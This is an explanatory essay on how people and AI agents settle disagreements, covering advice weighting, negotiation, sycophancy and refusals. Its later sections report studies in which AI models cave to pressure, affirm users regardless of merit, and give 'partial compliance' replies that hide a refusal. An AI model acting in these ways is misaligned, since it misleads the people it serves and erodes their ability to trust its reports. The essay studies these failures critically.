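In most everyday use, the manager makes the final decision and treats the agent's judgement as advice. Researchers measure the influence of advice by how far a person's estimate moves towards it. If the manager expects the flights to cost 3,000 euros, the agent says 4,000 and she settles on 3,200, she has moved a fifth of the way, so the weight of advice is 0.2. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the agent, 0.5 if she settled on 3,500 and 1 if she adopted the agent's figure.

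People usually change their estimates less than they should after hearing someone else's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. Averaging the estimates is usually the most accurate strategy, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but people average only some of the time. Adding advisers doesn't solve the problem, since people gave other opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them (Yaniv et al., 2012).

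People may discount advice partly because they know their own reasons but not their adviser's. They might therefore weigh an agent's forecast more fairly if it came with evidence. Discounting can also be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that the habit looks like an error in the laboratory but protects people outside it, where an adviser may mislead them. For example, a manager who doesn't know whether a travel agent's software earns commission has good reason to give its advice less weight.

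Algorithms may also lose their influence quickly when they make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than an algorithm's.

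Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. The results may conflict partly because people in the later study generally hadn't watched the algorithm fail. If so, a new user might defer to the agent too much at first and then give up on it after one bad forecast. Both reactions would be poorly calibrated, since one error is weak evidence of the agent's overall accuracy. Most of this research also concerns one-off decisions, but the manager will consult her agent repeatedly.

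In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people chose an imperfect forecasting algorithm much more often if they could change its forecasts. The size of the permitted change made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but didn't need much. The manager might be happier to use the agent's fare forecast if she could move it by up to 5 per cent. The 5 per cent limit would also reduce the damage if her changes made the forecast worse, as people's edits made sound plans worse in the experiment by He and colleagues.

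### Deliberating with an AI

A recommendation from an AI that is only partly right is hard to use if a person can only accept or reject it. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system for discussing the parts of a judgement separately. They tested it on predicting whether a US university would admit a graduate applicant, using artificial profiles that included grades, test scores and the strength of recommendation letters.

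The discussion had four stages. First, the person stated how much each detail raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The system then showed the AI's figures next to the person's and pointed out large differences. Next, the person and the AI discussed these differences. A language model (GPT-3.5-turbo) handled the conversation, and a separate statistical model supplied the AI's opinions and data. After each round, both the person and the AI could revise their figures.

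The AI revised its opinion by taking a weighted average of its own figure and the person's. The AI's figure gets a weight of (1 − U)/(1 − U + S), where U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, each from 0 to 1. The person's figure gets the rest. Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add 13 percentage points to the chance of admission, and the person thinks they subtract 5. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.3, the AI's figure gets two thirds of the weight, and its new opinion is +7 percentage points.

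The language model scored the strength of the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic, evidence and depth. This scoring could reward people for arguing well even when they were wrong. It also made the AI's concessions hard to interpret. Of the 48 people who used the system, 11 thought the AI changed its opinions too much, and 13 weren't sure why or how it changed them. One wondered whether his argument had persuaded the AI or its designers had programmed it to give way.

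The experiment had 153 participants, all of whom had been admitted to a US graduate programme. Each judged four applicants. One group deliberated with the AI, and a second made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and then decided. A third group worked alone. The researchers chose hard cases, on which the AI was right only about half the time, compared with 80 per cent on the full set of test cases.

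| | Deliberation | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Failed to follow the AI when it was right | 32% | 29% |
| Weight of advice (median) | 0.085 | 0.538 |
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.47 | 5.52 |
| Time per decision (median) | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

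All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in how often people failed to follow correct recommendations. People who deliberated followed fewer wrong recommendations, and there was no clear evidence that they rejected more correct ones. They were also slightly more accurate than people who worked alone, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The fall in trust was probably deserved, since the AI was wrong on half the cases people discussed. Deliberation also exposed bias in the AI, which added 11 percentage points to an applicant's chances for being from the US and subtracted 4 for being from Asia. Fifteen of the 48 people noticed biases in its opinions. A designer who judged the system by its trust ratings would have preferred the version that led people to accept more errors. The lower rating might be too low for ordinary cases, on which the AI is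 more often right.

Deliberation added about three and a half minutes to each decision and produced one more correct answer for roughly every 14 decisions, or about 45 minutes of discussion per extra correct answer. That could be worthwhile for choosing a graduate student or buying non-refundable flights, but hardly for picking a restaurant.

The comparison can't show which part of the system helped. People who deliberated stated a view on every detail, talked to the AI and watched it change its mind, and any of these might have improved their decisions. Both groups made a prediction before seeing the AI's, so that step alone doesn't explain the difference. Ma and colleagues call the study exploratory and warn that the results may not hold when the AI is usually right. If the adviser were good, a median weight of 0.085 would be serious egocentric discounting.

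More recent work gives reasons to be careful about how an AI conducts such discussions, but doesn't settle whether deliberation helps when the AI is more accurate. *Who Does What?* (2026) advises designers to decide whether agreement between the user and the model would improve the task, since they can set up a model to encourage either agreement or disagreement. Neither the study by Ma and colleagues nor the robot experiment by Matthews and colleagues, in which dialogue also lowered trust, shows what happens when an agent that is usually right disagrees only occasionally.

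### A procedure for judgements that nobody can look up

If either the manager or the agent is much better at the task, the decision should usually depend mostly on that party's judgment, and a long discussion may only reduce its influence. Otherwise, the research supports a five-step procedure, although the evidence for the steps comes from different tasks and no experiment described here tested them together.

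Suppose the flights for the offsite cost 3,000 euros today. The manager wants to wait a week because she expects the price to fall, but the agent expects it to rise.

1. **State the judgements separately.** The manager writes down her forecast before she sees the agent's, so that it doesn't influence hers. She expects 2,700 euros and the agent expects 3,400. Each also gives a probability that the fare will rise, because "fairly sure" could mean different things to them.
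2. **Locate the point of difference.** They compare their reasons one at a time. It turns out that they agree about how fares usually change as the date approaches, but she expects an airline sale and the agent has given that possibility no weight.
3. **Exchange evidence.** The manager forwards last year's sale announcement, and the agent shows her the fare history for the route. Mirsky and colleagues say that people must be able to challenge an agent's premises and see how the challenge changes its conclusion. Here the agent can recalculate its forecast with a sale included.
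4. **Update.** The agent finds that last year's sale covered only some of the flights the team could take, and lowers its forecast to 3,200 euros. It tells her that the announcement caused the change, so she doesn't mistake it for politeness. If she had merely repeated that fares would fall, it would have had no new reason to move. She raises her own forecast to 2,900.
5. **Record what stays disputed.** They still disagree about whether the fare will rise, and the manager decides to wait. The agent notes both forecasts, the reason for the remaining difference and her decision. A week later it adds the actual fare, and after enough such entries they will both have a better idea of how much weight each other's forecasts deserve.

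## Settling disagreements about goals and terms

A record of past forecasts can help the manager and the agent decide whose judgement to trust on fares, but it doesn't help when people agree about the facts and want different things. Suppose the manager and the finance team both accept that the riverside hotel costs 20 euros a night more than the company's cap, and that the cheaper hotel would mean an hour a day on the bus. The manager thinks saving the hour is worth the extra money. Finance, which would have to approve an exception, thinks it isn't. They need terms that both can accept, and the agent acts for both.

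### Whose interests the agent represents

When two people bargain, each usually wants something for themselves or for a client. An AI agent gains nothing itself from a cheaper hotel, so if it resists a user's request, the user needs to know whose interests it is protecting.

An AI agent often protects the business that deploys it. A traveller who asks an airline's chat agent for a refund is really asking the airline, which would rather keep the money. She should be as careful about what she tells the agent as she would be with the airline's staff, however friendly the agent sounds.

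The interests at stake may also belong to someone outside the conversation. A 6 a.m. flight to Lisbon saves money, but one of the manager's colleagues would have to find childcare to catch it. Third parties are also a reason for an agent to check what users tell it. *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, by Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, mentions a crowdsourced relief effort in Haiti in which some people lied about the size or condition of their settlements to influence where help went. An agent that believed them would have harmed the people who told the truth.

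The agent may also resist a request because of rules set by the company that developed the model. If the manager asks the agent to tell the hotel that a competitor has offered a lower rate when none has, the agent should refuse.

Sometimes a user's own goals conflict. In January the manager asked the agent to help her keep the year's travel spending down, and in April she wants the more expensive hotel. The agent can remind her of what she said in January, but she is entitled to change her mind.

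Ramchurn and colleagues criticise research on human-agent interaction for tending to ignore the competing interests of the people involved. Users can easily overlook these interests too, because an agent sounds the same whichever one it is defending. If the agent says "Finance doesn't allow this" instead of "I can't do that", a manager knows whom to argue with.

Negotiation theory assumes that each party gains or loses from the result and can refuse a bad offer. These assumptions often don't fit an agent and its user, since the agent has no stake and can't make concessions for other people without their permission. If the conflict is only between a manager's own aims, she has the authority to settle it. The agent shouldn't tell her that it will book a riverside hotel if she accepts cheaper flights, because it would be demanding a concession for something she is entitled to decide.

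The theory fits the manager and the finance team much better, because each has something the other needs. Finance can approve the exception, and the manager can accept less convenient flights. The agent can carry proposals between them, following whatever rules determine whose instructions prevail when its principals disagree.

### Positions, interests and fallbacks

In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury distinguish positions (what people demand) from interests (why they demand it). In their example, two men in a library quarrel about how far to open a window. The librarian asks each man why. One wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught, so she opens a window in the next room. If she had asked only how far to open the window, they would probably have settled on a gap that suited neither.

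The manager's position is that the team should stay at the riverside hotel, and finance's is that nothing above the cap is allowed. When the agent asks for reasons, it learns that she doesn't want her team to spend their evenings on a bus, and that finance is less worried about 20 euros than about other teams demanding the same exception. A minibus from the cheaper hotel might satisfy both, if it fits within the 9,000 euros.

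Fisher and Ury also advise people to work out their best alternative to a negotiated agreement, meaning what they will do if the talks fail. Nobody should accept terms worse than this fallback. The terms that both sides prefer to their fallbacks make up the zone of possible agreement. If no such terms exist, the agent should say so instead of pressing for a compromise.

An agent can help by checking, before bargaining starts, what will happen if there is no deal. Suppose the manager and finance both assume that the team would then meet in a rented room near the office. If another company has already booked that room, both would lose more by failing to agree than they think.

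### Trading one issue for another

In integrative negotiation, the two sides look for terms that are better for both, often by trading concessions on issues they value differently. Suppose there is no minibus and two issues remain, the hotel and the flights. The manager values getting the hotel she wants at 70 points and the flight times she wants at 30. Finance, applying the company's policy, values keeping to the room-rate cap at 30 points and buying the cheapest flights at 70. If they meet halfway on an issue, each gets half the points that issue is worth to them.

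Splitting both issues evenly gives the manager 35 + 15 = 50 points and finance 15 + 35 = 50. If she gets the riverside hotel and finance gets the cheapest flights, each gets 70 points.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. He showed that this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including that no other available deal is better for both sides and that parties in identical situations get the same. Suppose the rented room is worth 30 points to each side. The table compares the two deals with a third, in which finance gets the cheapest flights and meets her only halfway on the hotel.

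| Deal | Manager | Finance | Total | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| Trade the hotel for the flights | 70 | 70 | 140 | 40 × 40 = 1,600 |
| Cheapest flights, halfway on the hotel | 35 | 85 | 120 | 5 × 55 = 275 |

Each side's gain over its fallback doubles from 20 under the split to 40 under the trade. The product is four times as large, but it only ranks the deals and doesn't measure how much better the trade is. Nash's rule has the advantage of working even when the two sides' points aren't comparable. If the manager scored everything out of 1,000 instead of 100, every product would be ten times larger and the trade would still come first. The total of 140, however, means little unless a point is worth as much to her as it is to finance.

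A party with a better fallback gets better terms. If the manager could borrow a partner company's office, which she rates at 60, she would reject the split because it gives her only 50. Nash's rule would then give her the hotel and about an eighth of what she wants on the flights, so she would get roughly 74 points and finance 62.

The trade works only because the two sides have different priorities. If the hotel were worth 70 to finance as well, the two sides' totals would add up to 100 under every division, so one side could gain only if the other lost.

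Few people could say that a hotel is worth 70 points to them. The agent can learn enough by asking the manager to choose between packages, such as the riverside hotel with a 6 a.m. flight or the hotel with the bus ride and a 10 a.m. flight. It then has to propose her preferred package to finance, since the cap applies until finance grants an exception. Finance may refuse to negotiate the cap.

### What trust adds to a negotiation

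Somebody has to know both sides' priorities to find the trade, and people have good reasons to hide them. Suppose finance learns that the manager cares most about the hotel and will accept any deal worth more than 30 points to her. It can then hold out for the last deal in the table, which gives her 35. She would accept, though she would have got 50 by keeping quiet and splitting both issues.

Kong, Dirks and Ferrin (2014), in *Interpersonal Trust Within Negotiations*, reviewed the evidence on whether trust helps people out of this dilemma. They defined trust much as Mayer and colleagues did, and predicted that people who trust their counterpart engage in more integrative behaviour, such as sharing their priorities and proposing packages, and less distributive behaviour, such as making extreme offers or withholding information. They expected these changes together to improve joint results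 and satisfaction.

Kong and colleagues expected trust to be less strongly linked to the trusting person's own result. Openness can increase the total value of a deal, but it also lets the other side take more of it. They found no published study designed to test whether trusting the other side benefits the person who does it, although negotiation teachers often assume it does.

Individual studies had produced conflicting results on whether trust makes any difference. Kong and colleagues combined 38 independent samples of two-person negotiations and found considerable support for their model. They also confirmed that three conditions mattered: how many of the issues the parties could trade, whether the trust was mutual, and which kind of trust the researchers had measured.

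The analysis combined correlations, so some of the link may run the other way, because people may become more trusting when a negotiation is going well. The negotiators were also people, and each could gain from the deal. Someone talking to an agent has to consider how it will behave and who else will learn what she tells it.

The kind of trust probably matters too. Kong and colleagues argued that people decide whether to protect themselves mainly by judging the other side's honesty and fairness, while their willingness to solve problems together also depends on the other side's ability and benevolence. A manager who thinks the agent is excellent at finding hotels but suspects it reports to finance has little reason to reveal the worst terms she would accept.

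The agent should therefore tell her what it will pass on before it asks. It might say, "I'll tell finance which package you prefer, but not the least you would accept." It can honestly say this only if finance can't read the conversation. If finance can read it, the agent should warn her and ask only about packages, because choosing between them reveals less than stating her limit.

### Being heard when the answer is no

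If finance still refuses the exception, the manager's reaction will depend partly on procedural fairness, which is whether she thinks finance reached the decision fairly. *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (Lind and Tyler, 1988) concluded that fair procedures have more effect on people's opinion of an authority than on how they feel about a particular outcome. If finance hears her out, she may still hate the bus but think no worse of finance.

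In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested why having a say matters to people. Students did a task for which an experimenter set a work goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but even those who spoke afterwards rated it as fairer than those who had no say did.

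People therefore seem to value being heard for its own sake, as well as for the chance to influence a decision. This is slightly worrying for anyone designing an agent, because it suggests that an agent could improve people's opinion of it by inviting objections that nobody will read.

When a person with authority listens, they show the speaker some respect, even if they have already made the decision and won't change it. But it takes an agent almost no effort to ask for the manager's views and reply that it understands how important they are. If the agent doesn't pass her views on to anyone, she may feel that the company has heard her when nobody there has, and any trust she gains in its procedures would be unearned.

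The agent can earn that trust without having any power over the decision if it passes her reasons to finance. This holds even if she doesn't get the exception, since finance might read about the bus ride, refuse anyway and raise the cap next year. A designer can check whether the invitation is real by asking what would have been different if the manager had said nothing. If nothing would have been, the agent should tell her that the decision is final and whom she can complain to, and not ask for her views as though they could affect it.

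The order in the experiment also suggests that the agent should ask for her reasons before it sends the request to finance. It could say, "I can't approve this. Finance decides on Thursday, and I'll include whatever you'd like them to know." However, the finding comes from students dealing with a human experimenter, and people may care less about being heard by an agent.

### How agents bargain under pressure

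*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which tests models on eight aspects of teamwork, including handling conflict. In the 30 conflict tasks, the model has to bargain with a teammate over how to divide resources and find the deal worth the most to both sides combined.

Each model did the tasks alone with all the information, then with a cooperative teammate, and then with one that pushed for its own split, tried to make the model feel guilty and threatened to leave. The teammate followed a branching script. Other language models labelled each of the tested model's messages, for example as complying or challenging, and the label determined the teammate's next line. The table gives the average results for the five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that Wu and colleagues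 call frontier models.

| Percentage of runs | Found the best joint deal | Accepted the teammate's weaker split |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | n/a |
| With a cooperative teammate | 84 | 6 |
| With a teammate who applied pressure | 14 | 81 |

The models asked about the teammate's needs in 99 per cent of the runs under pressure, so neglecting to ask wasn't why they failed. In one task, two groups of campers were sharing food, water and firewood, and the other group's leader claimed the water and firewood for a sick grandfather. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points in total. When the leader threatened to walk away, it accepted the leader's split, worth 37.

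Many sensible people would take the 37 points. If a walkout would leave both groups with nothing, holding out for 39 is worthwhile only if the chance of a walkout is below about 5 per cent (2/39). Across the pressured runs, the deals kept 95 per cent of the best joint points on average, so the models usually gave up little of the total. The benchmark's scoring is strict for a negotiation in which campers who fail to agree would go home without any water. A model gets no credit for accepting a slightly worse deal, but half credit for holding firm without reaching the best one.

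A small drop in the total can be a large loss for one side. In the offsite example, suppose the agent is presenting finance's case and the manager threatens to cancel the trip unless she gets better flights as well as the hotel. If the agent concedes until the total falls by 5 per cent, from 140 to 133, the manager gains about 5 points and finance loses about 12, more than a sixth of what it had. The agent would need finance's approval to concede that much.

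The change from 6 to 81 per cent is also a bad sign in itself, because the models could already work out the best deal. Across all 18 models that Wu and colleagues tested, the model had objected at least once in 86 per cent of the runs in which it eventually conceded.

More reasoning didn't help. Opus 5.5 gave in to the teammate in 90 per cent of runs at its default setting and 96 per cent at high effort. Being a better teammate in other respects didn't help either. Nemotron 3 Ultra had the second-lowest score on the whole benchmark but the highest on conflict, although it may have earned some of that conflict score by refusing to change its position.

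People found these negotiations hard too. Wu and colleagues took 13 of the public tasks from recorded negotiations between people, and only one of the 13 pairs reached the best joint deal. The frontier models reached it in 24 per cent of runs on the same tasks. This doesn't show that the models are better negotiators, because the people were bargaining for their own points while the models were aiming for the best joint result.

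The results don't directly measure sycophancy, in which a model gives way to the person it serves, because the teammate was neither a real person nor the model's user. But they suggest that when someone rejects a proposal, the agent should identify what has changed before it accepts worse terms. Repeating the same demand more angrily is not a reason to concede. A new fact about the grandfather could change which split is best, and a credible threat to leave could make it sensible to settle for less if the deal is still better than the fallback.

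Developers can also train models to negotiate. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-14B, practise against a copy of itself on 1,100 invented dilemmas. The two copies played opposing characters, such as one who minimised cost and one who maximised quality, and had up to seven turns to agree on a concrete plan. Another language model decided whether they had agreed and scored the plan on how well it expanded people's ability to act. The trained copy learned from these scores, and the paper reports that it became much better at resolving conflicts without losing its general language skills.

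In this training, any dialogue that ended without an agreement scored zero. That discourages endless vague discussion, which the researchers had seen in models trained without negotiation. It could also teach a model that any deal is better than none, even though both sides should sometimes take their fallbacks. Since the frontier models in the benchmark already conceded too easily, developers using this method should probably include cases where the model does best by walking away. The evaluation used AI judges and no human users.

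### When a person negotiates with an AI

A person may be at a disadvantage when negotiating many terms with an AI that can keep track of them all. *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) studied this with 32 people, who played tenants negotiating a lease with GPT-4 as the landlord. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to maximise its own score and not to compromise just to be fair.

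Each person negotiated over one, three, five and seven issues, in varying order. Every issue had seven options, and each side could see only its own points. One issue was which utilities the rent included. The landlord scored most from "none", which gave it 95 points and the tenant 5. The tenant scored most from "all inclusive", which gave the tenant 110 points and the landlord 20. The middle option gave the two sides 120 points in total, 15 fewer than the 135 they would get from "all utilities and cleaning". Tenants could earn a bonus of up to $30 for doing well.

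The tenants' results, measured as a share of the most they could have earned, held steady from one issue to three. They then fell by about one standard deviation from three issues to five, and by about the same amount from five to seven. With more issues, people also returned to earlier proposals more often, felt more frustrated and were less confident in the outcome.

The joint result didn't change significantly with the number of issues, so the landlord may have gained some of what the tenants lost. A company that judged its negotiating agent by joint results alone could miss this shift.

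People then repeated the negotiations with a visual aid that estimated which options the landlord might accept. It first treated all seven options on an issue as equally likely, then updated the estimates after each offer. If the landlord's first offer was option 4, for instance, the basic rule gave that option an estimated probability of 40 per cent, the options on either side 20 per cent each and the other four 5 per cent each. The system also adjusted the estimates for options that the landlord had avoided and for erratic behaviour. It then coloured the promising options green, except those that were bad for the tenant.

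With the aid, the tenants' results no longer fell significantly as issues were added, and joint results were higher overall. Everyone used the aid in the second half of the session, though, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The aid shortened the conversations according to the paper's results section, but lengthened them according to its discussion.

Three issues isn't a general limit either. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai didn't test four, gave every issue equal weight and used one fairly old model. They also deliberately kept trust and rapport to a minimum, so the experiment is about mental effort and doesn't show how people bargain with an agent they trust or suspect.

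An airline's agent might want to settle the fares, baggage, seats, deposit, payment date, change fees and name changes for the whole group. The manager's own agent could help by keeping track of the offers and showing her which combinations are still possible.

The agent can first remove any issue that neither she nor finance cares about, so that she has only a few to consider. It should settle the remaining issues together, because if it settled the hotel first and the flights afterwards, she and finance might well compromise on each and end up with 50 points apiece.

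## Holding a position, giving way and declining

Suppose the flights to Lisbon connect in Madrid, and the agent recommends a four-hour stop instead of a 50-minute one. The two flights use different terminals, and the agent estimates a one-in-five chance of the team missing the second flight after the short stop. The manager objects because they don't want to wait four hours. The agent has to decide whether to change its estimate and, separately, which flights to book.

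### A test for answering pushback

How the agent should respond depends on whether the manager's objection adds evidence, a preference, an instruction she has the authority to give, or only pressure.

If she forwards a notice that both flights now use the same terminal, she has supplied evidence. The agent should check that the notice covers these flights and then change its estimate. It might reply, "That makes the walk much shorter. I now put the risk at about one in twenty, so I'd take the short stop too."

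If she says "I'd rather risk it than have everyone sit in an airport for four hours", she has expressed a preference, which doesn't change how likely the team is to miss a flight. The agent could answer, "Then the short stop suits you better. The risk is still about one in five."

If she says "I understand the risk, book the short stop", the agent should book those flights. She decides which flights to take within the budget, so she doesn't need to give a reason. The agent might add, "Done. If you miss the connection, the next flight leaves at six." It shouldn't reopen the argument or pretend that she has persuaded it.

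If she says only "That's ridiculous, it'll be fine", she is pressuring the agent. The agent could reply, "I still think it's about one in five, because you'd have to change terminals. Do you know something about the airport that I don't? I can book the short stop if you want it anyway."

An agent should therefore change its estimate in response to evidence and the booking in response to preferences and instructions, but change neither in response to pressure. An agent that says "You're right, it's probably fine" after hearing a preference is being sycophantic. This does harm even though she wants the short stop, because she might then schedule a client dinner for the evening they land. An agent that refuses to book the short stop because it disagrees with her makes the opposite mistake.

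Many objections combine some evidence with an instruction. If someone says "I've done that connection dozens of times, just book it", the agent can lower its estimate of the risk a little and book the flights. "Finance has already approved it" is a factual claim about authority, so the agent should check with finance before spending money that the manager can't commit alone.

A flat contradiction can also be evidence the first time someone makes it. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the flights use different terminals, and the manager says they don't. Someone in her position might say this 60 per cent of the time if the flights shared a terminal and 5 per cent of the time if they didn't, so she is 12 times as likely to say it if she is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of different terminals fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 12. The agent should be only 43 per cent sure, and it should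 look the terminals up. If it can't, and she repeats the claim more forcefully, it should stay at 43 per cent, because she would probably repeat it whether or not it was true.

An agent that holds its position may also persuade people when it is wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when an AI disagreed and explained itself in text, people with no experience of AI gave up their own answer 76.7 per cent of the time if the AI was right and 73.3 per cent of the time if it was wrong. This is another reason for the agent to point the manager to something she can check, such as the terminals printed on the tickets.

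### What people think of an AI that disagrees

Passing this test may make an agent less popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) separately measured how well an AI model keeps to correct answers and how people rate it. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with three personas (sets of instructions) and with none.

The objective persona had to judge claims on their merits and change its position only for a good reason. Its prompt included a version of the rule about pressure: "If the user repeats an assertion more forcefully, that is not new evidence". The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed the user's view first and then gently raised any concerns. The hard-sycophantic persona never told users they were wrong, and it backed down whenever they objected. The table gives results from automated tests as percentages.

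| Persona | Correct on general knowledge, with no pressure | Correct after repeated challenges | Told both sides of a quarrel that they weren't in the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0 | 81.9 | 19.4 |
| Baseline (no persona) | 54.3 | 59.6 | 24.6 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6 | 44.7 | 40.7 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6 | 8.7 | 62.7 |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so their figures can be compared only within each column. All four versions had about the same amount of knowledge, but they responded very differently when a simulated user kept arguing for another answer. Milder pressure did much less damage. When the user only questioned an answer, the share of incorrect changes ranged from 4.2 per cent for the objective persona to 15.4 per cent for the hard-sycophantic one.

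No people took part in those tests. The ratings come from a study in which 200 people each discussed three policy proposals (stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one version of the model. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.73 for the objective persona and 4.26 for the baseline. People were also less satisfied with the objective persona (3.76 versus 4.41) and found it less respectful. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures, perhaps because the baseline was already very agreeable.

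The study doesn't show that greater accuracy was the reason people trusted the model less. None of the policy questions has a correct answer, so nobody saw the objective persona defend one. The instructions also told the objective persona to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, and the sycophantic ones to be warm, so people may have objected to the objective persona's curtness more than to its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

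The objective persona did not clearly help people more, either. Participants changed their opinions in 36 to 39 per cent of discussions, whichever version they talked to. They became less confident in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6 per cent with the baseline. Losing confidence may be a healthy response on a contested question, but the evidence for an overall difference between personas was weaker after correction for the number of tests. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with the model's feedback. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic one, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts.

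*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that agreement itself wins trust. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. They then read an AI's reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds.

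In both experiments, people trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its replies about 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again. They were also surer afterwards that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, the differences on a seven-point scale were about one point for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to make amends. The first experiment also varied whether the AI's replies sounded human or machine-like, and the effects held in both styles. This suggests that style doesn't fully explain them, although people will probably find a reply in their favour kinder however it is worded.

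People might get used to an AI that challenges them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied this with 1,364 people over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). A control group used no AI. Everyone else had up to 12 conversations about personal matters with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one questioned the user's reasoning, but all three had the same instructions on tone.

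People kept preferring agreement throughout the study. They found the sycophantic version more understanding and more helpful than the other two, and were more inclined to act on its advice. The main results don't include a measure of trust, but an intention to act on advice is close to what Mayer and colleagues mean by trust.

The appeal of the sycophantic version seems closer to relation-based than performance-based trust. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that it scored higher than the neutral version on understanding, recognising people's strengths and making them feel certain, but not significantly higher on practical advice or new perspectives. The manager might feel that an agent that always agrees with her is on her side, without thinking it any better at booking flights.

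### When people learn who was right

People in these studies never found out whether the AI had been right to disagree. If they had, an AI that stood its ground might have won back the trust it lost. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In its first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. Everyone saw the correct answer after each conversation.

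The model disagreed with each student in two of those four conversations, always about an answer the student had been confident in. The table shows how often students then adopted the model's answer.

| The model's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

People learned from the answers. But trust in the model that was always right had little room to rise, since people went with its answer in 80 per cent of disagreements before they had seen how reliable it was. The rise to 95 per cent is also uncertain, because each figure in that row comes from only about 21 people, so the difference is roughly three people. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on AI generally starts high and falls when people see mistakes, rather than building up as the AI proves reliable. At the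 end, students rated the reliability of the model that was always right at 4.1 out of 7, barely more than the 3.9 they gave the one that had been right half the time.

When people didn't see the correct answers, they couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one. They accepted the always-wrong model's answers 48 per cent of the time and the always-right model's 38 per cent of the time. Users are therefore likely to give an agent little credit for correctly holding its position unless they find out that it was right.

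Researchers don't yet know whether the loss of trust from a justified disagreement lasts. To find out, they would have to measure people's trust after the agent disagreed with them, show them who was right, and then measure their trust again. Jones and colleagues measured whose answer won and asked for ratings only at the end.

Real outcomes are also harder to learn from than an answer key. Jones and colleagues point out that outcomes often come late and depend on many things besides the advice. If the agent correctly estimates a one in five chance that the team will miss its connection, the team will still catch it four times out of five, and the manager will probably conclude that the agent was too cautious. To check this, she would need a long record of such warnings, like the one the agent keeps of its fare forecasts.

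### Declining a request

The manager may also give an instruction she has no authority to give. Suppose she writes, "Pay for the non-refundable rooms now and I'll sort it out with finance later." The agent could answer, "I can't pay for those until finance approves them. I can send the request now and ask the hotel to hold the rooms until tomorrow." This reply tells her what the agent won't do, why, and what it can do instead.

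According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), early work by Wester and colleagues (2024) on the wording of refusals found that people often saw brief denials as more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or pointed them elsewhere.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with 480 people, who each judged eight replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful. Participants played a part, such as someone collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or someone who wanted to use the jokes against a group of people. Each reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of related help, "partial compliance" or full compliance.

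People liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial compliance came second. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or offered related help fell between partial compliance and flat refusal. The survey had no question about trust.

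Partial compliance is less attractive than it sounds. Zheng, Hu and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague reply that seems cooperative and doesn't disclose the refusal. Their participants read a single reply and had no task to complete, so they never discovered what was missing. Some may have rated it highly because they didn't realise that the system had refused.

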